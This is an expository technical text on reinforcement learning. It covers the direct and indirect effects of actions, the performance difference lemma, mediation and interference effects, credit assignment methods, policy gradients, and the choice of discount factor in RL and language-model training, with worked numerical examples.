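The proof starts from the fact that, on average, the advantage at step t equals Rₜ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ). If we multiply this by γᵗ and sum over all steps, the value added at each step cancels the value subtracted at the next, which leaves the discounted rewards of the new policy minus V_old(s₀). *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) proves a version in which the new policy may change over time.

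The occupancy measure makes the formula shorter. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ)[P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The difference in expected discounted return between the two policies is then 1/(1 − γ) times the average of A_old, with states weighted by the new policy's occupancy measure.

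For an owner who never shows the offer, showing it once has an advantage of 0.0710. This is slightly more than 0.067 because a free home is worth less to an owner who never shows the offer, so losing it reduces the return by less. An owner who starts with a free home and always shows the offer has a free home for 0.6358 of the discounted time. The lemma gives 10 × 0.6358 × 0.0710 = 0.451, as expected.

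If we had used the old policy's state frequencies instead, the calculation would have given 0.504, which is 12 per cent too high. Under that policy, the owner never shows the offer and has a free home for 0.7097 of the discounted time. The calculation would account for the time each extra booking blocks, but not for the owner having fewer chances to show the offer as a result.

In other problems this mistake can turn a loss into an apparent gain. Consider an agent that moves between two rooms:

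| Room | Action | Reward | Next room | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | 1 | A | Yes | No |
| A | Move | 2 | B | No | Yes |
| B | Go back | 1 | A | Yes | No |
| B | Stay | 0 | B | No | Yes |

Under the old policy, both rooms have a value of 10. Moving out of A has an advantage of 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = +1, and staying in B has an advantage of −1. An agent that starts in A and follows the old policy never visits B, so weighting the advantages by the old policy's discounted visit frequencies predicts a gain of 10 × 1 = 10. But the new policy receives a reward of 2 once and then nothing, so its return is 8 lower than the old policy's. Weighting by the new policy's frequencies gives the correct change, because the agent spends one step in A and nine discounted steps in B, and 1 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = −8.

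The old frequencies are nearly right if the policy changes only a little. Suppose the agent follows the new policy with probability α at each step and the old one otherwise. The value of the policy then changes by 10α − 18α². The first term is the change calculated from the old frequencies, and the second corrects for the time spent in B. The mixture improves on the old policy if α is below 5/9, and the best α is about 0.28.

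Kakade and Langford prove a lower bound on the change in value for any such mixture. In the two-room example, this bound guarantees an improvement for α below 1/9, and at α = 1 it equals the actual change, a loss of 8. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, therefore moves only part of the way towards each new policy.

State frequencies also affect what an agent can learn. In a two-state simulation by Kakade and Langford, each state influences the policy's gradual improvement in proportion to how often the policy visits it. As the agent learns to remain in one state, its share of time in the other falls from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷. Learning in the rarely visited state almost stops, although the agent needs that state to earn more reward. The advantages, weighted by the current state frequencies, can therefore all be small even when a much better policy exists. To remedy this, Kakade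 and Langford restart the agent from a wider range of states.

The lemma is also useful when only part of a policy changes. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) adapts it to a change in one component of a recommendation system. The action values then need to describe only that component, but the states must still come from the changed system.

### Actions with no immediate reward

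Since the direct and indirect effects add up, an action that earns nothing immediately can still be the best one. Suppose the owner can close a free home for one step to repaint it, and that every customer who arrives afterwards books, with or without the offer. After repainting, a free home is worth 2.75. The repainting step earns nothing, so repainting is worth 0.9 × 2.75 = 2.475, more than the 2.225 from always showing the offer. Compared with showing the offer once and tossing a coin afterwards, repainting has a direct effect of −0.350 and an indirect effect of +0.779. But if γ is below about 0.795, the owner should never repaint.

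An action can also be useful solely for what the agent learns from it. A shopkeeper's current supplier earns the shop 0.6 per step. A new supplier would earn it 1 per step if reliable and lose it 3 per step if not, and the two cases are equally likely. An inspection takes one step, during which the shop earns nothing, and shows whether the new supplier is reliable.

After the inspection, the shopkeeper can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so inspecting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Staying with the old supplier is worth 6, and placing a trial order with the new one is worth 6.2, even if a single order would reveal as much as the inspection. Compared with buying from the old supplier, inspecting has a direct effect of −0.6 and an indirect effect of 0.9 × (8 − 6) = +1.8.

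The inspection doesn't change either supplier, so to fit it into the definition we have to treat the shopkeeper's probability that the new supplier is reliable as the state, which is a standard approach to partially observable problems. The inspection moves that probability from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. If the shopkeeper ignores the result, the indirect effect is zero and the inspection wastes 0.6.

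### Dependence on later decisions

Changing the policy followed later can reverse the sign of an indirect effect. Suppose guests would pay 0.5 per step for breakfast. If the owner never serves it, the figures for the rental home don't change. If the owner always serves it, and still tosses a coin to decide on the offer, an occupied home is worth 3.902 and a free one 3.659, so a booking moves the home into the more valuable state. The direct effect of the offer is still +0.100, but its indirect effect is +0.022 instead of −0.033. The indirect effect changes sign when breakfast brings in 0.30 per step, the same as a free home.

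An estimate of the indirect effect therefore applies only to the later policy under which it was measured. If the owner introduces breakfast after measuring the effect of the offer, the measurement is out of date even if customers respond to the offer as before.

Statisticians face a similar choice with sequences of medical treatments. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes a comparison that Robins proposed in 1986 to determine whether the first treatment changes the final outcome if everyone receives the second. Giving everyone the second treatment removes any effect that the first has by changing who gets the second. An action value includes this kind of effect because the policy chooses later actions based on the state.

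### When the model leaves out part of the state

A model can represent an indirect effect only if its state records the change that causes it. Suppose the owner records whether the home is free or occupied but not whether it has been repainted. In a model with only these two states, repainting leads to an ordinary free home, which is worth 2.012 to an owner who tosses a coin.

Compared with showing the offer, repainting still has a direct effect of −0.350. Its indirect effect appears to be only +0.115, the benefit of being certain to have a free home at the next step. The estimated total effect is therefore −0.235, but the true total is +0.429, so following the model would mean choosing the worse action.

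After a repainting, free homes with the same recorded state get more bookings than before, which violates the Markov property. An analyst could discover that the recorded state is missing something by checking whether earlier actions still help to predict bookings once that state is known. This check works only if the records continue long enough after the repainting for the difference to show.

### Direct and indirect effects in mediation analysis

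Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, uses the same two names for a different split. It asks how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through a particular intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the definitions that are now standard:

- The controlled direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes and the mediator stays at one chosen value for everyone.
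- The natural direct effect is the change when the treatment changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when the treatment stays off but the mediator takes the value it would have had with the treatment.

*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes the natural direct effect as what remains when the path from the treatment to the mediator is switched off.

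The rental home shows how much this can differ from the split of Q. The treatment is the offer, the mediator is the next state, and the outcome is the return. A free home becomes occupied exactly when somebody books it, so if we hold the next state at what it would have been without the offer, we also hold the booking fixed, and the offer changes nothing. Its natural direct effect is therefore 0, and the whole +0.067 is a natural indirect effect. In reinforcement learning, the direct effect is +0.100, because "direct" there refers to the reward at the current step, regardless of how the action produces it.

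If showing the offer also cost 0.02, the natural direct effect would be −0.02 and the direct effect on reward would be +0.08. The two definitions agree when the current reward depends only on the current state and action, and not on the chance events that also determine the next state.

The two parts of Q are also easier to estimate than natural effects. We can estimate both parts by taking each action many times in the same state and recording the rewards and next states, provided the state is complete. A natural effect combines the outcome under treatment with the value the mediator would have had without treatment, and we can't observe both in a single run. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* gives a condition that is necessary in most settings for estimating natural effects. In its simplest form, the condition is that the treatment must not influence any variable that affects both the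 mediator and the outcome.

Sequences of decisions often break this condition. Suppose we ask how much of the effect of today's offer on next month's income comes through its effect on whether the home is occupied on Friday. The offer also changes whether the home is occupied on Thursday, which affects both Friday's occupancy and later income. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) discusses a case in which the natural direct effect cannot be defined, because it is ambiguous whether that effect starts before or after an intermediate variable.

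### Effects on other units

In experiments on groups of people, "indirect effect" often means an effect on somebody else. In *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, Hu, Li and Wager (2021) consider n units, each of which receives a treatment or not. The average direct effect is the effect of a unit's treatment on its own outcome, averaged over all units. The average indirect effect is the sum of the effects of a unit's treatment on all other units' outcomes, again averaged over all units. Both effects are also averaged over the random treatments of the other units.

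One of their examples uses a simplified model of a study of farmers' insurance purchases. In this model, a farmer's chance of buying insurance rises by β₂ if the farmer attends a training session, and by β₃ times the share of the farmer's friends who attend. The average direct effect is β₂, and the average indirect effect is β₃. The definitions don't require a state or an order in time.

Hu and colleagues prove that if each unit receives the treatment independently with its own probability, the direct and indirect effects add up to the rate at which the expected average outcome changes as all the probabilities rise equally. If unit k receives the treatment with probability p, the expected average outcome is p times its expected value when k is treated, plus 1 − p times its expected value when k is not. Raising p therefore changes it at a rate equal to the difference between these two expected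 values, which is the effect of k's treatment on everyone, including k. Adding up these rates for all units gives the theorem.

We can apply the theorem to the rental home by treating each time step as a unit. Under the coin-toss policy, the home is free 0.625 of the time in the long run, so the offer's average direct effect on bookings at the same step is 0.625 × 0.10 = 0.0625. Its average effect on all later steps together is −0.0234. The sum, 0.0391, is the rate at which bookings per step rise as the owner increases the probability of showing the offer from one half. As in the two-room example, the state frequencies under the old policy are enough to calculate the effect of a very small change.

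These effects depend on the treatment probabilities in the experiment. If the owner almost always shows the offer, the home is free less often and the average direct effect falls to about 0.059. In *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026) distinguish such effects, whose definition includes the rule for assigning treatments, from comparisons between fixed conditions, such as treating everyone and treating no one.

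The choice of which effect to estimate matters for the size of an experiment. Karwa and colleagues show that when treatments are assigned without regard to who influences whom, and the analyst makes no further assumptions about outcomes, comparing fixed conditions can require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of others who influence each unit. For effects averaged over the experiment's own assignment rule, a sample that grows polynomially can be enough.

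### Direct and indirect effects of ride-hailing policies

*Policy Evaluation for Temporal and/or Spatial Dependent Experiments* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition much closer to the split of Q. The paper studies the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing's policies for matching drivers with orders and moving drivers around a city. A policy that sends drivers to one district affects income immediately and changes where drivers are available later.

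The two effects can be defined by dividing a day into intervals and comparing the outcome of using a new policy all day with that of using the old one all day. The direct effect is the sum, over all intervals, of how much the new policy would change the outcome in that interval if the old policy had been running until then. The indirect effect is the rest of the difference, which arises because the new policy leads to different states. The sum ends with the day, so there is no discounting.

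A company could measure each part of this direct effect by running the old policy up to some interval and then switching. The split still depends on which policy supplies the states. For a rental home that starts free, with γ = 0.9, changing from never to always showing the offer gives:

| States at which we measure the direct effect | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the old policy | 0.710 | −0.258 | 0.451 |
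| Those of the new policy | 0.636 | −0.185 | 0.451 |

(The 0.001 difference in the top row is due to rounding.) Luo and colleagues use the old policy's states. Splitting each advantage in the performance difference lemma into its direct and indirect parts gives the bottom row. Anyone reporting what share of a policy's effect is indirect therefore needs to specify which states they used.

To estimate the effects, Luo and colleagues fit two linear equations for each interval. With a single state variable S, and with A equal to 1 under the new policy and 0 under the old, these are

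outcome = k + bS + cA

next state = l + fS + gA

plus random errors. The direct effect is the sum of the c's over the day. Using the new policy in one interval changes the next state by g, which changes the next outcome by bg. One interval later the state still differs by fg and the outcome by bfg, and so on. The indirect effect adds up all these later changes. Luo and colleagues let the coefficients vary over the day and smooth them across neighbouring intervals to reduce noise.

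They applied the method to four experiments, each in a different city. Each lasted 14 days and alternated between the old and the new policy every half hour. The state consisted of the number of ride requests and the drivers' total time online, and the main outcome was the drivers' total income. A fifth experiment divided a city into 17 regions, which could have different policies at the same time, and used the number of requests as the state. For each effect, Luo and colleagues report a one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable if the policy did not raise income in that way:

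| City | Aim of the new policy | Direct effect on income (p) | Indirect effect on income (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer requests faster | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | Guide drivers to busier areas | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 3 | Guide drivers to busier areas | 0.700 | 0.589 |
| 4 | Balance idle time and pick-up distance | 0.198 | 0.168 |
| 5 | Not stated | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Three of the five policies thus raised income both directly and through later states. The policy in the fourth city increased the share of requests that drivers answered but had no clear effect on income. As a check, Luo and colleagues compared the old policy with itself in all five cities, and no p-value was below 0.126.

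We cannot tell from these results how large the indirect effects were. Didi's figures are confidential, so Luo and colleagues publish scaled data and p-values but no effect sizes. The tests are also designed to detect only increases, so an indirect effect that reduced income, like that of the special offer, would give a high p-value, which could also arise by chance.

The estimates also depend on which variables the state includes. Rain, for example, might increase both requests and income for a whole day. If the model omits it, the errors in the two equations are correlated, and the estimate of the indirect effect is biased. Luo and colleagues suggest two remedies. One learns how the state evolves from older data, from days when only the old policy was used. The other predicts the state from values far enough in the past that the shared disturbance has died away.

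Knowing the two effects separately can help identify a better policy than either of the original ones. When a new policy has a positive direct effect and a negative indirect one, Luo and colleagues propose using the old policy in the first half of the day and the new one in the second. The new policy then still brings immediate gains, but its harm can carry over into fewer later intervals.

### Effects through states and through other agents

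An action can have an indirect effect both by changing how the system behaves afterwards and by changing what whoever acts next decides. The term V(s′) includes both parts of the effect. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate them for a particular past event. They start with a record of what happened and ask how the outcome would have changed if one agent had acted differently at one step.

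They find the effect through other agents by keeping the original action but giving all later agents the actions those agents would have taken after the alternative. One might find the effect through states by changing the original action and keeping all later actions as recorded. These two effects need not add up to the total effect.

Suppose one agent left a door locked, and a second agent, seeing this, did not push it. If the first had unlocked the door, the second would have pushed it and got through, so the total effect of unlocking on getting through is 1. The direct effect is 0, because unlocking the door gets nobody through if nobody pushes it. The indirect effect, through the second agent's push, is also 0, because the push fails while the door is locked.

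Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by measuring the effect through states in reverse, starting from the alternative world, where the door is unlocked and the second agent pushes. Locking the door again while the agent still pushes changes the outcome by −1. The effect through agents minus this reverse effect is 0 − (−1) = 1, which is the total effect. They prove that the formula always holds and describe it as an extension of Pearl's result that the total effect is the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change.

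In one simulation, a clinician treats a patient with sepsis using advice from an AI system, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82 per cent. Of this effect, 45.6 per cent comes from the different decisions that the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards, and 54.4 per cent from the change in the patient's condition.

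Calculating percentages like these requires stronger assumptions than calculating action values. Two models can assign the same probability to every next state but give different answers about what would have happened to this particular patient. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume that the chance factors at different points are independent and that their influence on each outcome follows a monotonicity condition. Data on states and actions alone cannot confirm this condition, because every such decision process has a model that satisfies it.

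## How learning algorithms credit delayed consequences to actions

We could calculate the indirect effect of the special offer because we knew the chance of every booking and departure. A learning agent usually has only a record of the states it visited, the actions it took and the rewards it received. It has to work out from this record which earlier actions led to a delayed reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

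A chain of five states shows how the main methods credit a delayed reward to earlier actions. The agent starts in state 1, and each action moves it to the next state. The action in state 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0. With γ = 0.9, the true values of states 1 to 5 are 0.656, 0.729, 0.810, 0.900 and 1. The agent initially estimates every value as 0.

### Monte Carlo returns

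The simplest method waits until the episode ends. For each state on the way, it calculates the return G that followed and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The method is called Monte Carlo because it averages random samples of the return. Its learning rate α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the first episode moves every estimate in the chain halfway to its true value. State 1's estimate therefore reflects the reward after one episode, even though the reward came four steps later.

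The same update works for action values, with Q(s, a) in place of V(s). The action in state 1 then gets credit for everything that followed it, including rewards it did nothing to cause.

### Temporal-difference updates

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

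V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in square brackets is the TD error, δ. This update follows the Bellman equation but uses one observed step instead of averaging over all possible steps. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping.

In the first episode, the agent leaves states 1 to 4 with no reward and enters states whose estimates are still 0, so nothing changes. Only the last step has a TD error, which raises V(5) to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from state 4 to state 5 has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises V(4) to 0.225. The reward reaches one more state with each episode:

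| Estimate | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Monte Carlo, 1 episode | 0.328 | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Monte Carlo, 5 episodes | 0.636 | 0.706 | 0.785 | 0.872 | 0.969 |
| TD, 1 episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| TD, 2 episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| TD, 3 episodes | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
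| TD, 5 episodes | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |

The difference can affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent could also stop in state 1 and take a reward of 0.5, which is less than the 0.656 from continuing. The Monte Carlo estimate for continuing passes 0.5 after 3 episodes, but the TD estimate takes 12. Until its estimate passes 0.5, a greedy agent would choose to stop.

TD learning does better when outcomes are noisy. Suppose the final reward is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent visits state 1 for the first time after reaching state 2 a hundred times by another route. The Monte Carlo return is either 1.31 or 0, so it differs from the true value by 0.656 either way. The TD target is 0.9 × V(2), and if V(2) is the average of a hundred outcomes, the target's typical error is only 0.066. TD learning can also update during an episode, so it works for a process that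 never ends, like the rental home.

### n-step returns and generalised advantage estimation

Between the two methods lies the n-step return, which adds up n observed rewards before it relies on an estimate:

Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

The n-step return is the TD target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n is as long as the episode. In the chain, n = 2 moves credit for the reward back two states per episode, so state 1 first gets credit in the third episode instead of the fifth.

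Instead of choosing a single n, an algorithm can average over all of them. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, do this for the advantage. They subtract V(sₜ) from each n-step return and give the result a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Most terms cancel, which leaves a sum of TD errors:

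Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The estimate is the TD error alone when λ = 0 and the full observed return minus V(sₜ) when λ = 1. In the chain's first episode, when all the value estimates are 0, the only nonzero TD error is the 1 at the end. The first action therefore gets a credit of (0.9λ)⁴, which is 0.041 with λ = 0.5, 0.534 with λ = 0.95 and 0.656 with λ = 1.

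Once the estimates are accurate, a smaller λ assigns credit more precisely. Suppose the agent tries a new action in state 3 that ends the episode with no reward. The TD error is −0.81 in state 3 and 0 in states 1 and 2, where everything went as expected. With λ = 0, only the new action is blamed. With λ = 1, the actions in states 1 and 2 also receive −0.656 and −0.729, although neither was a mistake. Such undeserved credit and blame is noise that averages out only over many episodes.

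### Why delay makes both noise and bias worse

Monte Carlo estimates have high variance because the return depends on every chance event until the end of the episode. TD estimates have less variance but are biased as long as the value estimates are wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem, because more data reduces variance, while a biased method can settle on a poor policy no matter how much data it has.

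A longer delay leaves more time for chance events. Suppose an action raises the reward at some step by 1, and every step also brings a random reward of +1 or −1. An experimenter compares this action with an alternative by trying each repeatedly and averaging the undiscounted returns. To get an estimate of the difference whose typical error is half the effect, the experimenter must try each action 80 times if episodes last 10 steps and 800 times if they last 100.

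Discounting reduces this noise but also shrinks late effects. With γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, the number falls from 800 to 42 if the effect is immediate. If the effect comes 50 steps later, its weight is 0.005 and the number rises to about 1.6 million. A low γ therefore makes learning easier only when most of an action's effects come early.

Bias also builds up over a delay, since each state's TD estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. If a limited network makes every update 0.01 too low, the errors can add up to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 with γ = 0.9 and 1 with γ = 0.99. A longer chain of states takes more updates before the reward affects the estimates for the early states.

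Schulman and colleagues define a response function to describe how long an action's effects last. It gives the change in expected reward l steps after the action, compared with the policy's average choice. The advantage is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by γˡ. For the rental home under the coin-toss policy, showing the offer changes expected bookings by +0.050 at once, −0.015 at the next step, −0.003 at the one after, and so on. These effects shrink so fast that γ hardly affects the advantage, which is 0.034 with γ = 0.9 and 0.031 with no discounting.

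### Reward shaping

Another way to deal with a delay is to give the agent some reward earlier. A designer might add a bonus of 0.1 for every step forward along the chain. But if the agent can also step back, it can collect bonuses forever by moving back and forth.

Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replaces the reward with

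R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that moves to a better state gains the difference in potential and loses it if it goes back. Suppose the potentials in the chain are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the potential after the end is 0. The five rewards become 0.16, 0.14, 0.12, 0.10 and 0, so the first action now earns an immediate reward. Moving from state 1 to state 2 and back loses 0.038 after discounting.

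In the discounted sum, all the potentials cancel except the first, so the return from state s changes by −Φ(s) whatever the agent does. Schulman and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with showing that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The advantages also stay the same.

If the potential equals the true value function, the shaped reward is the TD error. Its expected value is the action's full advantage, and the action has no effect on the expected shaped rewards of later steps. Generalised advantage estimation uses a learned V as the potential and discounts the shaped rewards by γλ. If V is accurate, the extra discount reduces noise from distant steps and adds little bias, because the action has little effect on the expected shaped rewards there.

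### The policy gradient theorem

An agent can use estimated values by choosing the action with the highest one. Policy gradient methods change the policy itself. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in θ raises the expected discounted return J fastest. The policy gradient theorem states that

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) ]

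The term ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at step t more probable. For each step of the episode, the agent adjusts the policy in that direction in proportion to the action's value, Q. We can replace Q with the advantage without changing the average update, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so adding the same amount to every action's weight has no effect on average.

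The formula needs no derivative of the transition probabilities, so an agent can use it without a model of its environment. Q already includes the indirect effects of actions. In the rental home example, let the only parameter be the probability of showing the offer, currently one half. If the owner starts with a free home, the expected discounted number of steps with a free home is 6.71. At each of these steps, showing the offer rather than not showing it raises the expected return by 0.067. The expected return from the start therefore rises at a rate of 6.71 × 0.067 = 0.45 as the probability increases.

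The agent still has to estimate Q. REINFORCE estimates it with the observed return, which is unbiased but noisy. Actor-critic methods also learn a value function, the critic, and use it to estimate the advantage, often with generalised advantage estimation.

### The missing factor γᵗ

The theorem applies two discounts: Q discounts the rewards that follow an action, and the factor γᵗ gives less weight to actions taken later in the episode. With γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066, so an agent that followed the theorem would learn very little from the later part of a long episode.

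Most programs leave out the factor γᵗ. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, and found that none explicitly weights actions by γᵗ. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms mentions the omission, and two make false claims about the gradient.

Without γᵗ, the update no longer follows the gradient of the discounted return. Nota and Thomas prove that in general it isn't the gradient of any function, which answers a question Thomas raised in 2014. In their example, an agent continues from a first state to a second with probability p₁, and in the second state it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂, so the expected discounted return is γp₁p₂. The update without γᵗ gives a slope of γp₂ with respect to p₁ and a slope of p₁ with respect to p₂.

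If these were the slopes of a function of p₁ and p₂, the rises and falls around a closed loop would cancel. With γ = 0.9, suppose we raise p₁ from 0.2 to 0.8, do the same with p₂, then lower p₁ back to 0.2, and finally p₂. The changes are +0.108, +0.480, −0.432 and −0.120, which add up to +0.036 instead of zero.

The error is harmless in this example because both slopes still point upwards. It is also harmless whenever each state has its own parameters, because leaving out γᵗ then multiplies each state's update by a positive number. But a neural network shares its parameters between states, so the update from one state can cancel the update from another.

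Nota and Thomas show how badly this can turn out with an agent that must follow the same policy everywhere and has γ = 0:

| Step | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Earns 1 | Loses 1 |
| Second | Loses 2, then earns 100 | Earns 2, then loses 100 |

Action 1 is better for both the first reward and the total. With γ = 0, however, the agent computes an advantage of 2 for action 1 at the first step and an advantage of 4 for action 2 at the second. The theorem gives the second step no weight, because γᵗ is 0 there. Without that factor, the second step outweighs the first, and the agent learns to always take action 2. Its total is −99, the worst possible. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and add that longer problems can produce similar failures with γ = 0.99.

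*Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) explains such failures. The update captures how a new policy changes the value of each state but does not properly account for how the policy changes which states the agent visits. This can make a loss look like a gain, as the two-room example in the previous section showed.

The proof applies to the basic update, calculated from episodes generated by the current policy. Popular algorithms add other changes, and an algorithm can improve a policy without following a gradient exactly. Nota and Thomas accept that methods without γᵗ have worked well in practice, but consider the reason an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. This interpretation suits applications where γ is only an aid to learning.

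### Training with a lower γ than the one that judges the result

An algorithm can involve two discount factors, one that it uses in training and one that its designers use to judge the result. If γ is part of the goal, as when it represents an interest rate, the factor for judging the result is fixed, but the designers can still choose the one for training.

Schulman and colleagues evaluate their simulated robots by total undiscounted reward and treat γ as an adjustable training parameter. For a two-legged robot learning to run, γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the effective horizon was one or two seconds, while an episode could last twenty. A short horizon works for running because a bad movement soon leads to a stumble. The best λ was much lower than the best γ. A λ below 1 causes bias only if the value estimates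 are wrong, while a γ below 1 causes bias even if they are perfect.

A lower training γ can also protect against overfitting, which means treating chance patterns in the data as real. Suppose the owner of the rental home can take a certain reward of 0.7 now or try one of ten renovations. Each renovation gives a reward of 1 at the next step with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing. The owner has tried each renovation three times. With probability 0.74, at least one succeeded all three times, and a model fitted to these trials predicts that this renovation will always succeed. An owner who plans with γ = 0.99 then chooses it and earns about 0.5 on average, while one who plans with γ = 0.65 takes the 0.7 because the predicted reward is discounted to 0.65.

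*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that lowering γ when planning with such a model is equivalent to making some of its transitions random. Suppose the agent is judged with γ but changes its model so that, with probability ε at each step, it jumps to a state chosen at random. The jumps add the same amount to the value of every action, so the best action is the same as in the original model with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ. For example, planning with 0.9 instead of 0.99 is equivalent to assuming that one transition in eleven goes to a random state.

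A weakness of the method is that ε is the same for every action, whether the agent has tried it three times or ten thousand times. In the example, the owner with γ = 0.65 would also reject a renovation that had succeeded in all of ten thousand trials. Ideally, the protection against overfitting would weaken for each action as the agent gathers more data on it, but a single lower γ applies to every action regardless of how much data there is.

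Lowering γ in TD learning reduces the target by the decrease in γ times V(s′), which pulls the estimates towards zero. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for several TD methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the quantity the algorithm minimises. In their experiments, the benefit depended strongly on the amount of data, which states the data covered, and how quickly the starting state stopped affecting later states. A lower γ is therefore worth trying when data are scarce, but there is no general rule for how low it should be.

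### The discount factor in training language models

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is usually the next token, a word or part of a word. The reward often comes only at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (June 2026), reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. Responses have a limited length, so the return stays finite without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get only 0.00004 of the final reward.

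Agents that use tools or play games act over several turns, and in each turn the model responds and receives an observation. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task, compares their total rewards, and gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM* that this treats the whole interaction as a single action. The task becomes a bandit problem with γ fixed at 1, so the agent has no incentive to finish quickly.

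Liu and colleagues used a version of REINFORCE that allows any γ to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters to guess a number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model is told whether the number is higher or lower. Smaller values of γ led to fewer turns, approaching log₂ 50, or about 5.6, which Liu and colleagues give as the optimum. The model had learned binary search, in which each guess halves the remaining range.

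If success at the end earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the first guess gets more credit when success comes sooner. Its credit is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if success takes six turns and 0.9²⁴ = 0.08 if it takes 25. With γ = 1, the credit is 1 in both cases.

### When a discount penalises necessary steps

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested the discount on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents carry out tasks such as changing an alarm. Automatic checks decide whether the agent has completed the task. Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with three runs for each setting, and measured the share of 168 test tasks that they completed:

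| Parameters | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% (± 2.5) | 71.5% (± 0.5) |
| 9 billion | 68.2% (± 5.7) | 78.2% (± 2.6) |
| 35 billion | 65.1% (± 7.4) | 78.7% (± 0.9) |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations between runs. The gain for the smallest model is about as large as this variation, but the gains for the other two clearly exceed it. A second method, GiGPO, used with the largest model, completed 57.0 per cent of tasks with γ = 0.95 and 74.4 per cent with γ = 1. Changing γ made almost no difference with the smallest model.

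Discounting affects long attempts most. If we consider only the reward of 1 for success, the first turn of a 10-turn success gets credit of 0.95⁹ = 0.63, while the first turn of a 20-turn success gets 0.95¹⁹ = 0.38. Ma and colleagues then subtract the average credit of all turns in all attempts at the task. For these two attempts, the average is 0.70, so the first turns get −0.07 and −0.32. Averaged over all its turns, the shorter attempt gets +0.11 and the longer one −0.05. This part of the update makes the longer attempt less likely, even though it succeeded. Without discounting (γ = 1), every turn of both attempts would get 0.

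In the training records, with γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90 per cent of the groups in which every attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, that share fell to between 5 and 16 per cent.

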